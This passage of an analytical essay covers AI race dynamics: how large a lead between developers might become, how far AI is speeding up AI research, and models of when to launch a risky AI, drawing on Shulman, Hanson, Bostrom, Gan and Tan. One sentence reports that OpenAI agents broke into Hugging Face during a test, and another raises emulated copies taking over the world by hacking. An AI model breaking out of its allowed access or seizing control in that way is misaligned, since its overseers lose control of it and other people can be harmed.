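| 1.4 | 5.0 months | 7.0 months | 9.9 months | 2 times the start |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 7.4 times the start |
| 2.8 | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1.8 months | No limit |

In the last row, the equation gives infinite efficiency after a year, so something it leaves out would have to stop the process first. The row still shows why a lead of only a year did not reassure Shulman. Having ten times as much hardware also cuts every doubling time to a tenth, so even in the first row efficiency rises elevenfold in a year.

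The middle row gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware, and extra hardware only shortens the doubling time, so Shulman wasn't quite right that steady growth would need a different relation between knowledge and efficiency for each amount. A more serious weakness is that the equation treats a million researchers working for a month as equal to a thousand working for 83 years. A million researchers would often duplicate each other's work, and would have to wait for the same experiments.

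Shulman expected a government to provide the hardware by giving the project a large part of the country's server farms. If a private firm got there first, he thought its government would use national security law to take over the technology. A firm that somehow escaped this could have its emulations write books, music and computer games, sell them online without saying who made them, and spend the money on more computing. It could also make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had server farms to lend.

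### Whether the leader would sell

Hanson thought Shulman had made "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm with a profitable product becomes rich, but that rich firms have no special talent for finding the next improvement, and anyone else with money can also pay for research. When Yudkowsky objected that the firm with the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research, Hanson told him to look up *opportunity cost*, the value of what one gives up by using something in a particular way.

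Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and rents for $100,000. A competitor that rents one pays $100,000. A leader that uses one in its own laboratory pays $20,000 to run it and gives up the $80,000 profit from renting it out, so research costs both of them the same. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying from themselves at cost, they would all join large cooperatives, but that most conglomerates work better when broken up.

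Yudkowsky and Shulman replied that the leader need not rent out its engineers. Many software companies sell a service and keep their code private. Shulman argued that a firm with the only cheap emulations would get a vastly higher return on research than anyone else. He also argued that selling the technology would end the firm's monopoly, since intellectual property is hard to protect. Even a firm that cared only about profit might therefore wait and improve its product before selling it.

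Miller sided with Hanson on one point, arguing that if a competitor could expect to make money in the long run, investors would lend it whatever it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman answered that this works only if lenders can rely on the courts, which a borrower that had come through an intelligence explosion could ignore. Miller's argument also doesn't account for time, since a competitor with unlimited credit still can't hire a million first-rate engineers if only a few thousand exist.

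Hanson's arithmetic is correct for a leader that can rent out every engineer at the going price. But a million extra engineers would drive the price down towards the $20,000 they cost to run, so the leader would give up much less by keeping most of them for itself. And a government that had taken over the project would not be trying to make money by renting them out.

AI companies do some of both. They sell access to powerful models, which competitors can use for programming, but they also have unreleased models and guard their methods. When Anthropic let the research organisation METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

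### How months could become generations

In their 2011 outline, Shulman and Armstrong applied the argument to AI. They worried about a leader that gained many generations of technology at once because its research had become much faster. They did not expect any single generation to give its owner a decisive lead over rivals with the previous one. Nor did they expect AI-controlled weapons by themselves to upset the balance between great powers, because a state with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

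The first five nuclear powers acquired the bomb at intervals of four, three, eight and four years. The first two intervals might have been longer if the Soviet Union had not had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had not been a partner in it. The four-year American lead was not decisive, because preventing a Soviet bomb would have taken an enormous war. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a similar lead during an intelligence explosion could let the leader keep its monopoly with far less spending and far fewer deaths.

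Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and research speeds up tenfold when AI reaches a certain level. The leader then has three months at the faster pace before its rival reaches that level, and makes as much progress as it would previously have made in two and a half years. For a three-month lead to equal the four years that the Americans had, research would have to become 16 times as fast. The rival would still be only three months behind on the calendar, but that might be long enough for the leader to act if the technology is changing so quickly.

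This works only if the leader gets the speed-up first. If the leader sells access to the AI that does the research, its rival speeds up at the same time and the gap in progress stays the same. Hanson's question about selling therefore matters militarily, and a government that fears a rival has a reason to stop its own companies from selling.

### How far apart AI developers are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a common scale of benchmark scores to measure how long ago a public closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, had a score of 337, and the best closed model had 368. A closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score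 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and it has fallen further behind each day since. The gap narrows again with the next big release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average over a longer period at about four months. It also compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds open models 4.4 months behind, which means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long.

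So far this looks like the world Hanson describes, in which knowledge leaks and nobody stays far ahead. But the gap between public models can be a poor guide to the gap in power, partly because developers may have better models in private. Raschka points out that they may have reached these scores well before they released the models. A Chinese developer may also have a better model than the one it gives away.

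Benchmarks can also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

Two states with the same model may not be equally powerful. In Shulman's equation, the number of researchers is hardware multiplied by efficiency. If both states have downloaded the same model, one with five times as many computers can run five times as many copies of it, which is one reason governments care about chip export controls. A state must also turn its AI's ideas into working weapons, factories and software defences, and benchmark scores don't measure how well it does this.

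The gap also depends on what the leader releases, because followers learn from its products and papers. If the leader stopped publishing and selling, its lead might grow a good deal, and nobody outside could measure it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether a lead of a few months can become decisive depends on how fast AI improves itself. Shulman assumed that emulations would do all the research. AI does only part of it today, but its share is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI carried out by itself, with only broad human supervision, grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

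Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three things:

- how much research effort improves algorithms
- how much better algorithms improve AI
- how much better AI adds to research effort

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. They measure AI's abilities on an index by the research group Epoch AI, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared.

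The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. At that strength, an improvement leads to a second one 60% as large as the first, then a third 36% as large as the first, and so on. The total is two and a half times the original improvement, which is a large gain but not a self-sustaining one. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

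To measure the pace of progress, METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has therefore already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI.

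At twice the earlier pace, a three-month lead is worth what a six-month lead used to be. That is useful to a company but far from the sixteenfold acceleration in the example above. A faster pace also doesn't prove that AI is doing the work. According to Epoch AI, progress on its index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason at length before they answer. The leader also isn't the only company speeding up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are accelerating the company's research too, though unevenly.

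People in the field disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up research overall. Anthropic has estimated that its employees would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a 40-fold gain, and guesses that a fivefold speedup in their work would be enough. Anthropic's estimate is more plausible if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments.

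Full automation could change this. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called r, the returns to research effort, which corresponds to the relation between knowledge and efficiency in Shulman's equation. The rows of the table above have an r of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Progress slows down when r is below 1 and speeds up when it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

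Chan and colleagues list several things that might hold it back, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and tasks that AI can't yet do. Another is training time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is as long as Kimi's lag in December. A leader that far ahead might complete only one more training run before its rival caught up, however many brilliant researchers it had. It would have to find ways to improve a model without retraining it, or to train much faster.

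None of this evidence shows that a lead of a few months is decisive now. But it also doesn't support Hanson's confidence that emulation is just one more technology that lowers costs. Software that does AI research has features that few earlier inventions had, and the estimates of r allow for a sudden change.

### From a lead to a victory

A state that gets far ahead must still turn its advantage into control over rivals that don't want to obey. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much more powerful than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Its lead over China is much smaller. Mateusz also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off everyone who has tried to establish contact. This example is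 weaker, as Mateusz partly concedes, because the outside world has little to gain by forcing its way in.

Most wars are limited, meaning that a government fights for a particular aim and uses only as much of its strength as that aim seems to justify. The United States could have done far more damage in Afghanistan, but it held back for moral and political reasons. So a lead that is decisive for a government willing to do anything to win can be far from decisive for one with scruples or other problems to deal with. People who believe they are in the kind of total war Hanson describes will expect the winner to use its whole advantage, so they will think a given lead is worth more.

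A smaller advantage could still make the world more dangerous. Mateusz describes a scenario in which the United States would be sure to win a war with China but only with heavy losses, or could negotiate from a stronger position but would still have to compromise. Both countries would then have better weapons, and neither would be safe from the other. They might spend decades in proxy wars and displays of force, as the Americans and Soviets did.

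Even an overwhelming lead is temporary unless the leader stops the rival from catching up. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races* (2024), the writer Gwern asks what people who want the United States to beat China would do next. In Gwern's scenario, the Americans have advanced AI a year or two before the Chinese. China sees that it is possible, learns or steals some of the methods, and starts an emergency program. The Americans could sabotage that program, bomb it, try to have the United Nations ban it, or offer to share their AI if China stops. They could also do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest at the time, and that asking the AI for a plan would not help if the government were unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

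The history of the atomic bomb supports Gwern's argument. Von Neumann's proposed first strike might have preserved the American monopoly, but no American government was going to adopt it. Some people who want to race have a less violent plan. Mateusz cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who proposes that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. This could work if the benefits were attractive enough, but the prize may be smaller than it looks, because the winner would have to share it to get its rivals to accept the result.

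Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could give other states a reason to take or threaten pre-emptive action. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance. A state can lose much less by sabotage than by the preventive war in Fearon's theory. Sabotage is also especially useful against a short lead, since a cyberattack that delays a project by six months would put a leader that was three months ahead three months behind.

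The leader can sabotage its rival too, and better AI might help it both attack and defend. But the leader has to be willing to do so, and the rival has to be unable to retaliate. The leader also has to know that it is ahead. If the rival works in secret, the leader may spend its lead preparing for a threat that doesn't exist, or discover too late that the lead has gone.

### Using a lead for safety work

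A leader could instead use its time to make the technology safe. In the 2013 model, a developer with a large enough lead takes every precaution and still wins. Shulman and Armstrong imagined a more ambitious use, in which a state whose early AI systems gave it a decisive lead would enforce safety rules on everyone else, so that the world could take later steps slowly. This would ease the pressure to race, but only by giving one state the power that the others had raced to stop any rival from gaining.

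Fast emulations might provide time without that much power. Anna Salamon presented this idea, which she had worked out with Shulman, in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She explained that the United States built an atomic bomb four years before the next country. If a project with that lead had emulations that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, they would experience four thousand years before the rival caught up. They could spend that time working out how to build advanced AI safely. At a hundred times human speed, they would still have four hundred years.

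Salamon gives several reasons to prefer emulations for this work. Emulations start with human values, so their developers know roughly what to expect. The project could rely on the tests and saved copies that Shulman had described, and design much of the supervision before the first emulation existed. Emulations might also take a longer view than we do, since they need not die. And because they would speed up as computers did, computers would never seem to them to get faster, so they could more easily keep up with the AI programs they were studying.

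The extra time would help theoretical work more than experiments. An emulated mathematician running at a thousand times human speed could think for centuries, but a three-month training run on ordinary computers would still take three months, which the emulation would experience as 250 years. Running one mind a thousand times faster also takes about as much hardware as running a thousand minds at normal speed, so a project would have to choose between a few very fast thinkers and a large staff. Nobody knows how a human mind would cope with spending centuries among a small group of colleagues, many of them copies of itself.

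The leader also needs a lead in calendar time. If that lead is three months instead of four years, a thousandfold speed-up gives its researchers 250 years of thought, which is plenty for theory but doesn't leave time for a second long training run. The leader must also resist using its fast researchers to get further ahead. If it fears that its rival is closer than it appears, or cares more about winning than about safety, it has the same reasons to hurry as before.

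Salamon thought emulations would lead either to advanced AI, which emulated researchers could build faster than human ones, or to a lasting decision not to build it. If several groups had emulations, competition might erode the human values that made emulations attractive. A single family of copies might also take over the world by hacking or economic means. The proposal therefore works best for one careful leader, and much less well once emulations have spread.

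Salamon worried most about the difficulty of getting emulations first. Emulations need faster computers, better brain scans and a better understanding of how neurons compute, but progress in all three would also help people build AI that borrows from the brain without copying a particular person's. Such an AI wouldn't be guaranteed to have human values, and it might well arrive earlier because it wouldn't need a complete and accurate scan. Salamon was unsure whether more research funding would speed up emulations or this kind of AI more.

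Since then, AI has moved far ahead of emulation. If it stays ahead, AI systems will be the fast researchers who use a lead for safety work. They can already do some of this work, and Chan and colleagues think they could speed up safety research as well as everything else. But the emulations in Salamon's plan were attractive because people could trust them before the hard problems were solved. A developer that hands its safety research to AI has to judge results from systems that the research has not yet shown to be safe.

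## How long to wait: one developer's choice of launch date

Even a developer with no rivals would not wait for perfect safety. Each year of delay postpones whatever good the AI would do, and something else may go wrong in the meantime. A race causes only the haste beyond what such a developer would choose, and the 2013 model could not measure that extra haste.

### The waiting rule

Suppose a developer can choose when to launch its AI. If it launches at time t, the AI succeeds with probability p(t), which rises as safety work continues, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success today is worth 1, and the value of later success shrinks at a *discount rate* of r per year. This rate covers both impatience and the chance that a war or bankruptcy ends the project before launch.

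To find the best launch date, compare launching now with waiting a little longer, for a time dt.

1. Waiting raises the chance of success by p′(t)dt, where p′(t) is the rate at which safety is improving.
2. Waiting also costs a fraction r dt of what a launch is worth now, or r p(t)dt.

The developer should wait as long as the proportional gain in safety per year, p′(t)/p(t), is larger than its discount rate, r, and launch when the gain has fallen to r.

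As an invented example, let p(t) = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/2), with t in years. An immediate launch has a 50% chance of disaster, and each year of work removes 39% of the remaining risk. The chance of a safe launch initially grows at a rate of 50% a year, but that rate falls to 22% after one year, 11% after two and 2% after five. A developer with r = 2% waits about 5.1 years and launches with a 96% chance of safety, while one with r = 10% waits about 2.2 years and launches with an 83% chance.

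In this example, the risk at launch is r/(r + 0.5), regardless of the initial risk. If an immediate launch had a 90% chance of disaster, the patient developer would wait 1.2 years longer and still launch at a 4% risk. The impatient developer accepts a 17% risk even without rivals, so a dangerous launch alone doesn't show that competition made anyone careless.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose that a rival may launch first, at a constant rate of h per year. At h = 0.25, the rival takes four years on average. If the developer gets nothing when the rival launches first, waiting carries an added risk of losing the whole prize, and h adds to r. With r = 2% and h = 0.25, the wait falls from 5.1 years to about 0.7, and safety at launch falls from 96% to 65%. With h = 0.5, the developer launches immediately, at 50% safety.

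If the rival's arrival is worth v to the developer, the developer loses only p(t) − v by coming second. It then waits as long as p′(t) is greater than r p(t) + h(p(t) − v). At h = 0.25 and v = 0.25, it waits about 1.2 years and launches at 73% safety.

The value of v depends on enmity and on how careful the rival is. Suppose the rival's AI has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, so that v = 0.5(1 − e). With r = 2% and h = 0.25, the developer chooses as follows:

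| Rival | Wait | Safety at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 years | 96% |
| Careless, e = 0 | 2.0 years | 81% |
| Careless, e = 0.5 | 1.2 years | 73% |
| Careless, e = 1 | 0.7 years | 65% |

Total-war payoffs (e = 1) nearly double the risk the developer accepts, from 19% to 35%. The rival's carelessness adds the first 15 percentage points of extra risk, even without enmity. If a rival on good terms were itself 96% safe, the developer would lose nothing by coming second and would wait the full 5.1 years. At e = 1 the rival's care makes no difference, because the developer considers a safe defeat as bad as a disaster. Proof that a rival is careful could therefore slow a race between companies, but not one between governments that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

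(The rival here keeps to its own pace. Rivals who respond to each other come in the next section.)

### How much danger faster growth is worth

So far r has been just a number. Whether a lone developer should wait five years or two depends on what is lost by waiting and who loses it.

One drawback of waiting is slower economic growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should stop using AI. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society can stop at any time and keep its wealth. Jones calculates from American figures that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). Another year of AI is therefore worth the risk, because it adds 10% to consumption, while a 1% chance of death is equivalent to losing about 6%. As people get richer,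 a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists instead assume that well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. In Jones's main example of this kind, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI were twice as dangerous, society should never use it under either assumption.

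Longer life makes much larger risks worthwhile, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society takes all the risk at the moment it adopts AI. If well-being has a ceiling, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even instant infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%.

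Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. The rise occurs because deaths are part of the rate at which the future loses value in the model. Halving them cuts that rate from 0.55% a year to 0.05%, so the future counts eleven times as much. The jump to 91% depends on that half a percentage point, so the result is not much use as advice.

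Jones acknowledges that the model omits a more important consideration for a developer choosing a launch date, that waiting might make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to allow for pauses. The original code had an error. In the version Houlden released in August 2025, some delay is best for certain values.

### Whose deaths count

Deaths during the delay matter more than lost growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful AI would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never,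 launching raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows how long to wait for each of three starting risks. The last column, calculated from Bostrom's formula, gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Launch when risk is below |
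|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 97% |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

This is nearly the same as the waiting rule, with the death rate in place of r. If safety improves very slowly, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, so in the model launching immediately is best even at a 50% risk. A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly, and long waits are best only at rates in between.

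Ordinary impatience, represented by a 3% discount rate, lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 when the starting risk is 50% and progress is 10%. This is the opposite of its effect in the worked example. An impatient person cares less about living for centuries and more about the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth somewhat less than the one before, the wait rises again to 8.4 years.

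One of Bostrom's assumptions makes delay look more harmful than it is. He gives people 40 more years on average by assuming that 2.5% of them die every year from the start. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people alive today are decades from death. At that rate, the 19% in the table would be 6%. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so the right figure is between 6% and 19%.

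Counting future generations makes a far bigger difference. Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers only whether humanity survives. The only drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, wipes everyone out first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the AI's risk by a tenth each year, a developer following the waiting rule launches when the risk reaches about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes around 38 years, compared with Bostrom's 9.4. At today's rate, about 2.4 billion people would die in those 38 years, and a successful AI might have saved many of them.

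Binder points out that most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% chance of its own destruction each year would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore do harm, because such a government would launch at once, long before humanity should want it to. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found a similar effect between rivals, but here it can arise with a single government that fears for its survival.

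Bostrom's choice of whom to count has attracted the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it strange coming from a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to make people think about future generations. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for a thousand-year life. He argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Any vote might well divide people by age and health, since Bostrom finds that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

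Bostrom replied to comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend this view as correct all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another defended the focus on living people, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad.

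Such evidence suggests that most people put the living first, but not that they give future generations no weight. Even a small weight could justify a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent so many lives. Jones raises the related problem that his model and Bostrom's both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the first is much worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on.

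### Whether delay makes AI safer

All these waits depend on safety work continuing to reduce the risk, and it may do so much faster at some times than at others. Later in the paper, Bostrom supposes that safety work is fairly slow until the dangerous system exists, because researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once they have the real one, they can test it and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, and more slowly after that.

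In Bostrom's model, if the risk today is 50% and the system is five years of preparation away, the best plan is to launch 1.3 years after the system exists, when the risk is down to 20%. If the developer could have the system immediately, the best plan is to skip the preparation, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. The developer would accept about six extra percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice, to get the system quickly and then pause before launching it, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

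Bostrom also adds safety tests, which more dangerous AIs are more likely to fail. A fixed launch date is then a poor plan, because the developer should launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the risk at launch from 15% to 12%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Tests help only if the developer is willing to act on the results, which is harder when a rival is close behind.

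Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives reasons to pause earlier. Bostrom assumes an AI can cause a disaster only at launch, so a developer can safely keep it in the laboratory. In Gan's model, danger comes both from each step to a stronger AI and from every month a company operates the AI it already has. A pause stops only the first kind of danger, so it helps only if a month of research removes more of the danger ahead than a month of operation adds.

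Gan takes most of the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgment that a safety regime could cut the risk to about 40%. At that rate, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

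A pause at the start is then well worthwhile, because the first AI is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger comes later. A year's pause, with the computers used for AI research moved to safety work, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. But a pause in the last two months increases the risk, because the current AI is already very dangerous and few steps remain that the research could make safer. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only adds danger.

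Gan also tests Bostrom's idea that stronger AI makes safety research more productive. If productivity triples during development and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time to pause moves to just after month nine. Pausing then is only slightly safer than pausing at the start, with a risk of 27% instead of 30%. In this scenario, most of the benefit comes from pausing at any time before the dangerous stage.

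The disagreement is partly about whether an AI in a laboratory is dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, which supports Gan's assumption, but the incident doesn't show how dangerous a far more capable system would be under stricter controls. If developers could reliably contain such a system, Bostrom's late pause would look much better.

Bostrom warns that chips may pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Gan sees a safety benefit in the growth of computing power. In the scenario, a company's computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's pause it could follow its original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety work. But it would have to keep to that path even though it could go much faster.

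Gan includes a rival only as a deadline, assuming it would need about a year to catch up. The developer must also keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. It cannot meet both the deadline and this limit if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. A plan that spends the first year entirely on safety, and then puts all the spare computers into it, works if that productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of disaster, and the developer's customers would lose 13% of what the AI would have been worth to them over five years, including everything in the first two. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a government could not know in advance whether the plan would work.

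Bostrom calls using a lead in this way "burning" it. He considers it one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that the leading developers are now only a few months apart. In the worked example, a developer that knows its rival is exactly three months behind can spend all that time on safety and still launch first, but doing so raises its chance of avoiding disaster only from 50% to 56%.

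## Rivals who share the risk of disaster

In the waiting model, the rival keeps to its own pace whatever the developer does. Real rivals react to each other, and a disaster caused by one may also harm the others. This matters for the fourth premise of the race argument, that a racer bears only part of the danger its haste creates. If rushing might kill the people who rush, self-interest should slow them down. How much it does depends on who would suffer in a disaster and on what a developer expects to happen if it holds back.

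### When only the careless suffer

A *private* risk falls only on the careless developer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy successful teams. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully but turn careless if their opponent does. A careless team works faster and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

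Suppose careless teams work 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short, so the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two careful teams share a prize of 1 and expect 0.5 each. Two careless teams finish sooner, so over the same time each earns the equivalent of 0.75 if it avoids a setback. If the chance of a setback is above 33%, both teams are therefore better off when both are careful. But a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent equally likely to be careful or careless, a team does better by being careless until the chance of a setback reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though all teams would do better if they all took care. With five teams in each race, the 78% threshold rises to 94%.

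Han and colleagues also consider a shared risk, in which a careless team's setback destroys its careful opponent's earnings too. In a short race this changes very little, because a careful team that meets a careless one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. In a long race, where teams earn most of their money along the way, sharing the risk encourages carelessness, because a careful team no longer keeps its earnings when its opponent has a setback. For example, suppose precautions halve a team's income and nobody inspects the teams. If a setback hurts only the careless team, teams that start carefully and then copy their opponent do better than careless ones when the chance of a setback is above 25%. If the risk is shared, that chance must be above 50%.

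### When the danger cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) goes further and argues that the size of a disaster has no effect on the race if the disaster would hit everyone equally. Tan compares launching an advanced AI with letting a rival launch first. Suppose that launching lowers a side's payoff by 10, that success adds 100 to the launcher's payoff and nothing to the other side's, and that a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1,000. Either side's AI has an 80% chance of success.

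- Launching is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or −130.
- Letting the rival launch is worth −0.2 × 1,000, or −200.

Launching is better by 70. If the loss from a disaster were 2,000 instead, the values would be −330 for launching and −400 for not launching, and launching would still be better by 70. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for both choices, so it cancels out.

A developer facing such a rival should launch if success is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect to gain by launching only if success is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from a disaster raises the top of the region to 512.5 and leaves the bottom unchanged. Tan concludes that fear of a bigger disaster will not slow the race, and that a limited AI accident, which some people expect to serve as a warning, will not slow it by itself.

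The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the case in which neither side launches and each gets 0 rather than −130. Suppose the developer thinks that if it holds back, its rival will launch with probability x. Holding back is then worth −200x, so launching is better only if x is above 65%. If a disaster is worth −2,000, x has to be above about 83%. A worse disaster therefore does make the developer more cautious, unless it is sure that its rival will go ahead. This is an assurance game, like Grace's arms race with a 50% chance of doom.

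Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from AI going wrong would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side should assume the other will keep rushing. But Tan's result depends on assuming that a rival would continue even if the other side stopped, which is the point in dispute.

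The result also depends on the rival's AI being as dangerous as the developer's own. If the rival's AI has a 90% chance of success, letting the rival launch is worth −100, which is better than −130. The value is also −100 if the rival would launch a year later, after safety work raised its AI's chance of success from 80% to 90%. So the danger cancels out only if the rival is certain to launch an equally dangerous AI at about the same time.

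Tan does consider a developer who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of success, letting it launch is worth −300, so launching first is better by 170 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the cost of a disaster. It also lowers the threshold for launching, so the developer should now launch if its rival is more than 43% likely to. Tan's examples are Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building AI by saying that somebody responsible needs to do it, though they cannot all be more careful than the others. This part of the argument is more convincing than the cancellation, because it requires only that developers trust themselves more than they trust each other. In the 2013 model, too, teams with almost no enmity rush to stop a less careful team from winning.

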